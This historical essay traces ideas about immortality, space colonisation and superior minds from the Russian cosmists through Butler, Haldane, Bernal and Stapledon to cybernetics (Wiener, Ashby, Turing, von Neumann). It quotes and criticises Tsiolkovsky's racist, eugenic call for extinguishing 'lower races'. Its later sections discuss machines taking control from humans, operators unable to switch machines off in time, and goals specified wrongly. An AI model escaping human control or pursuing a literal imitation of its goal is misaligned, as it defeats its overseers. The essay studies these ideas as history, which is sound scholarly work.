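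Tsiolkovsky derived an ethics he called rational egoism from this theory. He argued that any atom may one day belong to any kind of body, so every atom has an interest in no body anywhere being wretched. He concluded that humanity should exterminate imperfect plants and animals. In 1928 he called for a battle against the "procreation of defective people and animals".

He applied the principle to whole peoples. In an essay he finished in 1918, he wrote that he did not wish to live the life of "the lowest races", among whom he named Black people, Indians and Papuans. He concluded that the good of every atom, even the atom of a Papuan, required "the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity". This argument is racist and eugenic. Eugenics was fashionable among educated people in Europe and America at the time, which helps to explain where he got the idea, but removing "imperfect" life was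 also one of the main things he expected a mature humanity to do.

Tsiolkovsky's argument fails even on his own assumptions. It requires that atoms keep no memory from one life to the next, since otherwise death would involve an experience of waiting or loss. But if nothing carries over, it is hard to see why an egoist should care about the bodies his atoms will later belong to any more than about a stranger's. If Tsiolkovsky replied that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, that would be a reason to relieve the people who suffer, and he had no evidence that the peoples he despised led worse lives because of their race. Physicists have also found no evidence of sentient atoms of ether.

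Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky are both called cosmists, but they disagreed sharply about death and about who should live. Fedorov thought death was real and the greatest of evils, and he wanted to restore every person who had ever lived. Tsiolkovsky wanted some kinds of people never to exist, and he thought immortality was already guaranteed at the level of atoms.

### The dying Sun and two billion Earths

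Tsiolkovsky also had reasons for leaving the Earth that do not depend on living atoms. He expected overpopulation, geological catastrophes and eventually the extinction of the Sun. When he was young, the Sun's extinction seemed fairly close by cosmic standards. The British physicist Lord Kelvin had calculated in 1862 that the Sun could not keep warming the Earth for many millions of years, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion. Astronomers now give the Sun about five billion years, although it will probably make the Earth too hot for life well before that, so a species that never leaves will still eventually die out.

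Tsiolkovsky also saw an immediate gain in conquering the solar system. In *Cosmic Rocket Trains* (1929), he wrote that it would yield two billion times the Earth's "energy and life", according to Siddiqi. Readers can check the energy figure with school geometry.

The Sun shines in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the distance *d* to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth blocks only a disc of its own radius *R*, with an area of π*R*². The share of sunlight that the Earth intercepts is the second area divided by the first:

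π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)²

The Earth's radius (*R*) is 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun (*d*) is about 149.6 million kilometres, so *R* ÷ 2*d* is about 0.0000213. The square of this is roughly 0.00000000045, or one part in 2.2 billion. Measurements of power give the same answer, since the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Tsiolkovsky was right about the energy, but his "and life" is a separate claim. About two billion people were alive in 1929, and if population rose in proportion to sunlight, it would reach about four quintillion (4 × 10¹⁸). Nick Bostrom later used a broadly similar method to estimate the number of possible future lives from the energy of stars. But living things also need matter, which Tsiolkovsky proposed to get by mining the asteroids. If the whole asteroid belt were spread evenly over a sphere around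 the Sun at the Earth's distance, each square metre would get about eight and a half grams, roughly a tenth of the weight of the same area of office paper. That might be enough for very thin mirrors, but the material for soil, air and houses would have to come from the planets.

Even with the full factor of two billion, expansion into space would only postpone the problem Malthus described. A population that doubles every twenty-five years grows by more than that factor in thirty-one doublings, or about 775 years. Only a lower birth rate could solve the problem, as Condorcet had said and as Fedorov, in his more drastic way, had accepted.

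Tsiolkovsky expected humans in space to change into a new species that fed directly on sunlight, and much later into a kind of immortal radiation. He wanted them eventually to stop being material in the ordinary sense. Fedorov had wanted to give people command over matter, but he had never called for a transformation like this.

### Biocosmists, blood exchange and the noosphere

After the revolution of 1917, some Russians thought that science under the new order might soon do almost anything. Around 1920, a group of anarchist poets led by Alexander Svyatogor formed the Biocosmists and demanded immortality and freedom of movement in space as basic human rights. When Lenin died in January 1924, they announced that they would start a programme to resurrect him. They published two journals, for which they wrote mostly poems against death, and soon broke up. Siddiqi judges that they had little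 influence on Soviet discussion of space.

Valerian Muravyov, a former diplomat, was an open follower of Fedorov. In a 1924 book on the mastery of time, he argued that a thing is a particular combination of elements, so restoring the combination brings the thing back and, to that extent, reverses time. A chemist does this on a small scale by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen and then recombining them. Fedorov had wanted to resurrect his ancestors from their own particles, but Muravyov thought the arrangement mattered more than the particles, which brings him closer to the idea behind uploading. He had little chance to develop this view, because the Soviet police investigated him in 1929 and he died soon afterwards.

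Alexander Bogdanov, a physician and early Bolshevik rival of Lenin, treated death as a problem of organisation. Between 1913 and 1922 he published *Tektology*, a general science of how parts form wholes. He argued that the same patterns recur in cells, machines, armies and systems of ideas, so a solution in one field can serve in another. One pattern was the "bi-regulator", in which two parts of a system regulate each other, as the pressure and speed of a steam engine can. This is close to what the cyberneticians of the 1940s called feedback. They could have read the German translation, which appeared in 1926 and 1928, but its availability does not show that they did.

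Bogdanov applied the theory to his own body. He reasoned that if an organism ages partly because it lacks what others have, two people who exchange blood might each make up for the other's weaknesses. He had described such exchanges among the Martians in his novel *Red Star* (1908), and in 1926 he founded an institute for blood transfusion in Moscow. In 1928 he exchanged blood with a student who had malaria and tuberculosis. The student recovered, but Bogdanov died. His proposal for extending life was the most concrete in the group, and he was the only member to test one on himself. Even if he had lived, though, a few exchanges without a comparison group could not have shown that the method worked.

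Vladimir Vernadsky, a geochemist, was the most rigorous of the scientists whom later writers have counted as cosmists. He studied how living things have altered the Earth's crust, waters and air, and he saw the biosphere as life acting as a geological force. He believed that human thought had recently become such a force too, since people were now moving and transforming matter on a planetary scale. According to Filosofia, Vernadsky and two French thinkers, Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, developed the idea of the noosphere, a layer of thought that grows out of the biosphere and reshapes it.

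This exchange is well documented. Vernadsky lectured in Paris in 1922 and 1923, Le Roy used the word "noosphere" in his own lectures in 1927, and Vernadsky later credited him with it. But Vernadsky and Teilhard meant different things by the word. Vernadsky was describing a stage in the Earth's history that geologists could study by its material effects. Teilhard, a Jesuit priest and paleontologist, thought that human minds were drawing together towards a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Vernadsky's claim that humans have become a geological force does not imply that history has any such destination.

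### Who had read whom

The writers now called cosmists had very little contact with one another. Fedorov's disciples printed only 480 copies of his first volume in 1906 and gave them all away. His third volume, according to the encyclopedia article *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich*, remained unpublished. Tolstoy and Dostoevsky had known of his ideas during his lifetime. In the 1920s a small circle of followers gathered around the Moscow poet Aleksandr Gorskii, who published a little book about Fedorov late in the decade. Siddiqi found that other Russians of the time who sought immortality did not cite Fedorov as an influence, and he thinks Vernadsky probably never heard of him.

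Tsiolkovsky seems to have seen Fedorov, perhaps only once, and never to have spoken to him. He mentioned Fedorov once in all his published and private writing, in an autobiography that editors printed in 1939, after his death. The printed text says that he "met" an employee of the Moscow library who turned out to be the well-known ascetic Fedorov, but Siddiqi checked the pencil manuscript and found that Tsiolkovsky had written "noticed". Reference works still make the link sound close. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fedorov as the young Tsiolkovsky's "teacher-mentor", and Filosofia says Tsiolkovsky regarded himself as Fedorov's disciple.

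Tsiolkovsky may have learned of Fedorov's common task later. An early biographer, B. N. Vorobev, reported in 1940 that, according to the family, Tsiolkovsky came across Fedorov's ideas as an adult, in magazine articles. In the 1960s the journalist Konstantin Altaiskii recalled Tsiolkovsky saying he had heard of them about ten years after Fedorov's book came out, which would be around 1916 or 1923, depending on the volume he meant. Both reports are second-hand, but on either date the ideas would have reached him too late to affect his 1903 rocket article. They could have affected his philosophical booklets of the 1920s, and Siddiqi considers it more than likely that he knew of Fedorov's book by then.

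There is better evidence for sources other than Fedorov. Tsiolkovsky credited Verne with the idea of space flight, and his library contained books by Gustav Fechner and Ernst Haeckel, German thinkers from whom he took much of his account of matter and consciousness. Siddiqi also finds unacknowledged allusions to Helena Blavatsky, the founder of theosophy, an occult movement with followers in Tsiolkovsky's town. Fechner, Haeckel and Blavatsky are more likely sources for Tsiolkovsky's living atoms than Fedorov, who had no similar idea.

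The novelist Maksim Gorky comes closest to linking Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky. He called Fedorov a remarkable and original thinker, and came across Tsiolkovsky's philosophy through a 1925 booklet. Gorky and Tsiolkovsky corresponded but never met, and nobody knows what Gorky thought of the other booklets Tsiolkovsky sent him. Soviet rocket engineers praised Tsiolkovsky constantly but never mentioned his idea of happy atoms. Filosofia nevertheless holds that Fedorov's metaphysics "implicitly motivated" the Soviet space programme. The programme's veterans published hundreds of memoirs in the 1990s, when they were free to criticise Stalin and Marxism, and Siddiqi reports that none of these memoirs contains any hint of such a motive.

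The later name "Russian cosmism" makes these writers look more like a school than they were. Fedorov had a few real followers, including Muravyov. The rest lived in the same country at around the same time and shared a confidence in science, but most of them could have reached their ideas without Fedorov.

### Superior minds without machines

None of these writers is known to have described a machine with a mind superior to a human's. Tsiolkovsky left so many manuscripts that such a passage may yet be found, but the idea played no part in any of their main arguments.

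The cosmists were nevertheless interested in greater minds. Tsiolkovsky believed that older and more perfect beings already lived elsewhere in the universe, and in 1916 he published a booklet on how society could cultivate geniuses. He expected higher intelligence to come from selecting and breeding people, while Vernadsky and Teilhard expected it from many human minds working together. Fedorov did call the body a machine, but he was arguing to materialists that they could repair it, and he hoped to revive the minds of dead fathers rather than build new ones.

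Bogdanov came nearest to imagining a machine superintelligence. On the Mars of *Red Star*, a statistical institute tracks every stockpile and workforce and calculates how much labour each industry needs. Boards in the factories display the results, which keep changing as workers respond to them. The system does a job that no single Martian could do, but it has no aims of its own, and the workers decide for themselves where to work. In 1947 Teilhard welcomed electronic computers as devices that would multiply the human power to calculate, much as optical instruments had extended human sight.

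## British writers on the successors of humanity, 1863–1957

The Russian cosmists left no known description of a thinking machine that surpasses humans, but Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, had published one before Fedorov wrote his main work. Butler read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated, and in June 1863 he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. In it he asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as masters of the Earth, and answered that people were already building it.

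### Butler's argument about machines

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. Machines vary from model to model, and people keep the better ones and drop the rest, much as nature selects among animals. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. Machines also change far faster than animals. Engineers kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

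Butler took little comfort from machines' inability to breed by themselves. People build, fuel and repair them, so people already do the work of a reproductive system. As long as machines needed this help, he expected them to treat humans kindly, as farmers treat horses and dogs. But he noted that machines already helped to make other machines. He ended by calling for people to destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, their slavery had already begun.

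Butler expanded the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has got rid of its machines. A scholar there warns his readers not to be reassured by how little consciousness machines have now, since a mollusc does not have much either. He also points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says clover has no reproductive system. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, highlights the economic part of the argument, which is that people spend labour and money on making machines "breed" better because they believe it is in their interest.

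This economic step answers the objection that humans, because they do the selecting, should end up with useful machines rather than masters. Butler argued that usefulness creates dependence, since each owner gains from the better machine and nobody ever decides whether everyone should come to rely on it. But people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as they do on wheat. To rule, machines would need something like aims of their own. Butler assumed that self-regulation would grow into this but did not show how.

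*Erewhon* also contains a counter-argument, from a second scholar who holds that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm of the man digging with it, and a forearm cannot be a rival species. The Erewhonians are not persuaded and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler seems to have taken the limb theory at least as seriously as the warning. He explained in the preface to *Erewhon* that it had led him to the theory of heredity he published in 1877, which he believed to be "quite sound". The limb theory works better for spades than for machines that act when nobody is holding them, which were the kind the first scholar feared.

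In 1879 the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled workers out of a job, and eventually the cleverest people too. The machines have no consciousness, and they might fill the planet with "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with nobody there to enjoy the silence. Butler thought she had "cribbed" the idea from *Erewhon*. She may have, but she could also have reached it without him. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she had read Darwin within days of publication, and that her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines.

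Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall came closer than either of them to describing a superintelligence. He told a Cambridge discussion club about a machine full of wheels joined by slack bands. Whenever two wheels turned together, the band between them would tighten, so the machine would learn to associate one event with another. Such machines might make copies of themselves with small variations, and natural selection would improve them. Marshall thought a very powerful one might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to". His paper was not published until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced anyone outside the club.

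### Haldane, Bernal and the redesign of the body

Butler's letter influenced later writers. Alan Turing cited him in 1951, and the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had done so earlier, in a talk at Cambridge. Near the start of *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1923) asked whether Butler was right that humans would end up as parasites on machinery. He had just described some Europeans in India looking at a new star, which most of them thought came from a collision. Haldane suggested that it might instead have been the last judgment of an inhabited world, or "a too successful experiment" with radioactivity. Condorcet had worried about a natural cataclysm, but Haldane was suggesting, twenty-two years before the atomic bomb, that a civilisation might destroy itself through its own research in physics.

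Most of *Daedalus* is about biology, and part of it is written as an essay by a dull student 150 years in the future. The student explains that babies now grow outside the body, which Haldane called ectogenesis. The University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis* quotes a passage in which fewer than 30 per cent of English children are still "born of woman". A small, selected group of men and women are the parents of each generation, and the student believes that civilisation would otherwise have collapsed because "less desirable" people had more children. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* (1924) that science would mostly serve the people who already held power.

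"The Last Judgment", a story in Haldane's *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927), looks forty million years ahead. The people of Earth live for their own happiness and run their machines on tidal energy. This gradually slows the planet's rotation, and the Moon eventually comes so close that it breaks up and destroys them. Meanwhile, a minority has bred a new kind of human for Venus, with a wireless sense that keeps each individual under the community's influence, awake or asleep. These descendants survive and plan to settle the galaxy, but they have given up most of what Haldane's readers would have wanted to save.

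The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who cited Haldane, thought breeding was too slow. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) expected rockets to carry people to permanent homes in space and surgeons to rebuild them for life there. He reasoned that a civilised worker's limbs take nine-tenths of the energy in his food and add little to his thinking. He thought the brain was what mattered, and that it could be kept alive with a supply of fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog.

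Bernal then described a possible life in which a person would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, dancing and making love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect its nerves to telescopes, microphones, radio receivers and mechanical hands. Bernal reasoned that if a nerve could be joined to electrical apparatus, it could also be joined to another brain, by wire or radio. Linked brains would share memories and feelings. A single brain might last three hundred or a thousand years, but the group could replace its members one at a time and never die.

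Finally, people would replace their brain cells with synthetic parts. Bernal wrote that this "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". Anyone who hopes to move a mind into a machine gradually needs this to be true. Bernal had recognised this by 1929, but he gave no argument for the claim. His method does avoid Bulgakov's objection to Fedorov's plan, that a reassembled father would only be a second copy, because gradual replacement never produces a second copy. But a person's behaviour might still continue after their conscious experience had stopped.

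Bernal doubted that everyone would accept this and thought humanity might split in two, with scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, changing themselves while the rest stayed as they were. In a secure Soviet state, he thought, the scientific institutions would gradually become the government and could keep the masses in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". The altered humans might have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defence", or they might leave for space and keep the Earth as "a human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were in one. Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance", a figure he based on a sketch of social trends, not a calculation.

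Bernal was more candid about danger than many later enthusiasts. He wrote that the risks to humanity and its successors would not shrink as they grew wiser, because "knowing more and wanting more they will dare more". People concerned about existential risk say much the same today. But Bernal called this daring "the essential quality of life" and did not conclude that anyone should slow down.

### Stapledon and his readers

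The philosopher Olaf Stapledon turned this kind of forecast into fiction. *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over two billion years. The third species builds the fourth, enormous brains housed in towers and kept alive by machinery. The brains enslave their makers and later exterminate them. They then find that without bodies they cannot understand much of what living creatures value, so they design a fifth species better than themselves.

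In Stapledon's novel, one artificial intelligence designs a superior one, although both are made of flesh and the process takes ages. Magazine writers were giving the same task to machines. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, machines in S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) design their own offspring and humans die out. In a 1935 story by the American John W. Campbell, a race builds a thinking machine and sets it to make better versions of itself. These stories appeared at least thirty years before 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion.

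The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Haldane, J B S* describes *Last and First Men* as an extensive elaboration of "The Last Judgment". The plots support this: in both, the Moon's approach forces humans to move to Venus, and two writers are unlikely to have thought of that independently within three years. The evidence for a link with Bernal is Stapledon's own acknowledgement of his influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), as reported in the encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*. This does not establish that Stapledon had read Bernal by 1930, when he invented the giant brains.

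*Star Maker* describes stars surrounded by a gauze of light traps that catch their energy. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for the waste heat of such structures, now called Dyson spheres. He wrote in his 1979 memoir that he had taken the idea from Stapledon, whom he had read in 1945. The memoir is good evidence of Stapledon's influence, because in it Dyson declined credit that others had given him. He also devoted a 1972 lecture to Bernal's book.

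The evidence about Good is much thinner. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay on cosmism and longtermism, says that Stapledon's hive minds led Good to think about networking computers and Paul Baran to theorise the distributed networks behind the internet. The essay takes this from *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a history by Freeman Dyson's son George that borrows Butler's title. The essay does not quote Good, cite a letter or say when he read Stapledon. Good may well have read him, since Stapledon was popular in Britain. But the claim is only about connecting computers, so even if it is correct, it does not show that Good got the idea of an intelligence explosion from a novel.

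### Eugenics and the word "transhumanism"

Many of these forecasts assumed that somebody would decide who should have children. Haldane promoted eugenics in *Daedalus*, but according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he later argued in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) that it failed both morally and practically.

The practical failure is easiest to see with a recessive condition, which appears only in people who inherit the same faulty gene from both parents. Suppose it affects one birth in 10,000. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, then one copy of the gene in 100 is faulty, because 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. About two people in every hundred carry a single faulty copy and are healthy. Now suppose that a government sterilises everyone who has the condition. If the share of faulty copies is *q*, in the next generation it will be

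*q* ÷ (1 + *q*)

so it falls from 1/100 to 1/101, then to 1/102, and so on. To halve the number of affected births, the share has to reach about 1/141. That takes 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years, and new mutations would make it take longer. Haldane had helped to create the mathematics behind this kind of calculation.

He had stopped believing in the eugenic laws of his time, but he still believed that humans should deliberately control their own evolution. At a London symposium in 1962 he suggested cloning people of proven ability and giving astronauts grasping feet like a gibbon's.

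The biologist Julian Huxley, a friend of Haldane's and the first director-general of UNESCO, stayed closer to organised eugenics. In 1935 he co-wrote a book attacking Nazi ideas about race, and he argued that nobody could compare the genes of rich and poor until both had decent living conditions. But he was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and in a 1962 lecture he recommended artificial insemination with sperm from outstanding donors.

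The Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used the word "transhumanism" in 1940, and Huxley used it in a 1951 lecture, though Huxley is often credited with inventing it in his 1957 book *New Bottles for New Wine*. Huxley defined it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". His essay is mostly about education, health, population and unexplored powers of the mind, and does not mention thinking machines or the brains in cylinders that Bernal had imagined in 1929. Bernal's programme looks much more like present-day transhumanism, but he did not use the word. Critics who trace the movement back to eugenics through Huxley are right that he was a eugenicist, but whether this discredits the ideas is a separate question.

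### Had Haldane or Bernal read the cosmists?

Both men admired Soviet science and eventually became prominent communists. Bernal's space colonies and Haldane's engineered humans resemble Russian proposals closely enough to raise the question of borrowing. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, places Bernal beside "Soviet thinkers such as Alexander Bogdanov and Nikolai Fedorov". The post notes a likeness but does not mention any contact. It also mislabels Fedorov, who died in 1903, as Soviet.

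No known evidence shows that Haldane or Bernal had read any cosmist when they wrote these works. Haldane first visited the Soviet Union in 1928, after *Daedalus* and "The Last Judgment" had appeared, and Bernal first went in 1931. Verso's *Red Scientist* says that Bernal wrote his book "before and while he was becoming a Marxist". In it he credited Haldane, Shaw and several other writers, but no cosmist. The dog experiment Bernal mentioned may have been Soviet, since Sergei Bryukhonenko was keeping severed dogs' heads alive in Moscow in the late 1920s, but Bernal did not say whose it was. Even if it was Soviet, it would show the influence of Soviet physiology, not of Fedorov.

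Bernal probably did not know Tsiolkovsky's work. He complained that earlier writers on space travel had thought only about exploring and visiting planets, and had "almost entirely overlooked" what humanity could gain by leaving the Earth for good, a point Tsiolkovsky had been making in Russian for years. Bernal also wrote that the Earth catches only "one two-billionths" of the Sun's energy, and Tsiolkovsky used the same figure in the same year to argue for settling the solar system. But anyone who knows the size of the Earth and its distance from the Sun can calculate this number, so the shared figure does not show that Bernal borrowed it.

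Haldane and Bernal could easily miss Russian publications, even in their own fields. In 1924 the biochemist Alexander Oparin published a booklet in Moscow on the chemical origin of life. Haldane proposed a similar theory in 1929 without knowing of the booklet, and later conceded that Oparin had been first. Bernal included a translation of it in his own 1967 book on the subject, so he was willing to credit a Russian predecessor once he knew of one.

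## Cybernetics and the self-improving machine, 1943–1965

Samuel Butler had expected self-regulating machines to develop aims of their own, but he had not explained how a machine could have an aim. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that a machine has a purpose if it uses information about its own errors to steer towards a goal. Over the next two decades, other researchers asked whether such machines could become more capable than the people who made them.

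### Purpose as feedback

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on if the room is too cold. Once the heating has warmed the room to the setting, the thermostat turns it off. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response opposes the error. A heater on a timer has no such feedback and runs for a fixed time whatever the temperature of the room.

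In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, whatever the object is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and argued that all such behaviour requires negative feedback. By this definition, a clock has no purpose of its own, even though its maker had one, because its hands do not move towards any final state. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose because the goal is part of how it works.

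Many scientists distrusted purpose as an explanation because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. A homing torpedo doesn't require this, because its rudder responds to the current error. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

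The theory also explained how purposeful behaviour can fail. Suppose a room is 8 degrees too cold and a controller corrects the temperature once an hour. If each correction removes half the error, the room is 4 degrees too cold after the first hour, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the room becomes 12 degrees too hot, then 18 too cold, then 27 too hot. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this kind of failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

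The definition of purpose is loose, as its authors admitted, because it depends on the observer's interpretation. It also does not show that a torpedo wants anything in the way a person does. But engineers could now ask precise questions about a machine's goal, such as which quantity the machine measures and whether its corrections settle down. They could also ask whether the machine's goal matched their own. For example, a thermostat beside a fireplace may work perfectly as a feedback device, keeping its own corner at 20 degrees, while the rest of the house, which the owner also wanted warm, freezes.

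### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a member of the Ratio Club, asked whether people could build something more capable than themselves. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used "regulator" to mean anything that keeps a system in a desired state despite disturbances. His law of requisite variety is, roughly, that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the variety of the disturbances. This seems to prevent a designer of limited capacity from controlling a system much more complicated than himself.

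Ashby got round the law by working in two stages. A crane driver cannot lift a locomotive himself, but he can move a lever that releases power from another source. Similarly, a person can build a regulator that gets most of its information from elsewhere. Ashby's example was a water bath that needs 100 temperature corrections a day for a year, 36,500 in all. Each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, which is one bit of information. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the designer has turned these into 36,500, an amplification of about 36 times. The law still holds because the thermostat gets the rest of its information directly from the water.

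Ashby then applied this to intelligence, arguing that solving a problem consists largely, perhaps entirely, of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, and that intelligence tests mostly score this ability. If machines can amplify selection, he reasoned, they can amplify intellectual power. He pointed out that genes already do something similar when they build a brain that learns far more than they could have specified. He hoped that people might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

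To show how fast selection can be, he imagined searching for one atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Checking a million atoms a second would take a machine some 3 × 10⁵⁹ years. If the machine could instead repeatedly halve the search area by testing which half held the atom, it would need only 243 tests and, at one test a second, would finish in just over four minutes.

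This works only if something can answer the questions correctly. Ashby knew that a searcher can select by groups only where there is a practical way to group the options. He thought this was common because most systems divide into parts that a searcher can deal with separately. It is much less clear that a chemist could learn which half of all possible molecules contains a cure for a disease. Ashby showed that a designer's knowledge does not limit what a machine can find, but not that clever searching makes every hard problem easy.

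Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* describes Ashby's amplifier as two linked systems, one that generates possible courses of action and one that selects among them by a criterion that comes from outside. A chess computer limited to a programmer's list of good moves can play no better than the programmer, but it can play better if it compares more moves than the programmer could and remembers what worked. The programmer still chooses what counts as winning. Ashby's amplifier could therefore be far more intelligent than its maker without choosing its own goals.

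### Von Neumann's self-copying machines

The mathematician John von Neumann, who attended the Macy conferences, approached machine self-improvement by studying reproduction. In a 1948 lecture he observed that machines usually produce things less complicated than themselves, as a car factory does. Self-copying also seems to lead to an infinite regress, since a machine that contains a complete plan of itself would need a plan of the plan, and so on.

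Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the same description twice. His design has a part A that builds whatever a written description specifies, a part B that copies any description without interpreting it, and a part C that controls the other two. The machine starts with a description of A, B and C together. C first has A build a new A, B and C from the description. It then has B copy the description and puts the copy inside the new machine, which can now do the same. Cells also use DNA both as instructions and as something to copy, but biologists did not discover its structure until 1953.

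If a machine's description of itself changes by accident, its offspring will differ and will pass the difference on. Von Neumann concluded that above a certain level of complexity, machines could produce others more complicated than themselves. Butler had supposed that people would serve as the machines' reproductive system, but von Neumann's machines could reproduce without them. Von Neumann showed only that it is logically possible for a line of machines to improve. Most accidental changes to a working design make it worse.

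Many people also credit von Neumann with predicting the "singularity". The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, which his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, published in 1958, a year after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was changing human life ever faster. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by growing without limit.

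The sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam was summarising a conversation from memory and did not separate his friend's words from his own. Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer in a December letter that he had drafted the tribute "in haste" to meet a deadline. The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines.

### Turing's two broadcasts

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

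Turing's mention of Butler is firm evidence that he knew the novel, but he had different reasons for expecting machines to improve. Butler compared machines with evolving species, whereas Turing had in mind machines that learn. Neither explained why a more intelligent machine would try to take control. Butler's argument about human dependence could partly fill this gap, since people might hand over control without any machine trying to take it.

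In another broadcast the same year, Turing said that even if people kept machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes this forecast together with the sentence about machines taking control, but the two come from different talks, so Turing did not say that machines would take control within that period.

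### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In the early 1950s Wiener thought machines were so much simpler than the brain that their only dangers came from human stupidity built into them. He had changed his mind by December 1959, when he gave a lecture in Chicago that *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in, which had led many people to dismiss Butler's predictions.

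Wiener's main evidence was a draughts program from IBM. Simple game-playing programs gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest score. A learning program could also review past games, work out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and then use those. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the IBM program could beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

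Wiener thought people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had acted. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work but whose nerves no longer carry signals about the position of his limbs, so that he falls over. An operator may likewise have an off switch but not know in time that he should use it. A machine that acts faster than people can follow poses this danger even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

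The second part of Wiener's warning was about goals. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The magic in such tales is dangerous because it grants wishes literally. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine whose actions are fast and irrevocable, they must first check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

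One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouses with bottles he could not sell. Another was a machine for fighting a nuclear war, which would have to learn from war games because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of "national survival". The nuclear example is more convincing because a nuclear attack cannot be undone, whereas a factory owner who counts his stock can correct the mistake.

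Wiener also argued that intelligence and obedience conflict. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both clever enough to help them and completely subservient, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. This analogy is weaker, because a slave already has interests that conflict with his master's. Wiener did not show that a machine would acquire such interests just by becoming more capable.

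In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Sungook Hong (2004) connects the article with a wider unease about automation. He reports that the number of general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing rose from seven in 1951 to 7,500 within ten years. He also says Wiener thought Butler's fictional takeover had become a reality, but Wiener wrote only that the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve.

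Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He held that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

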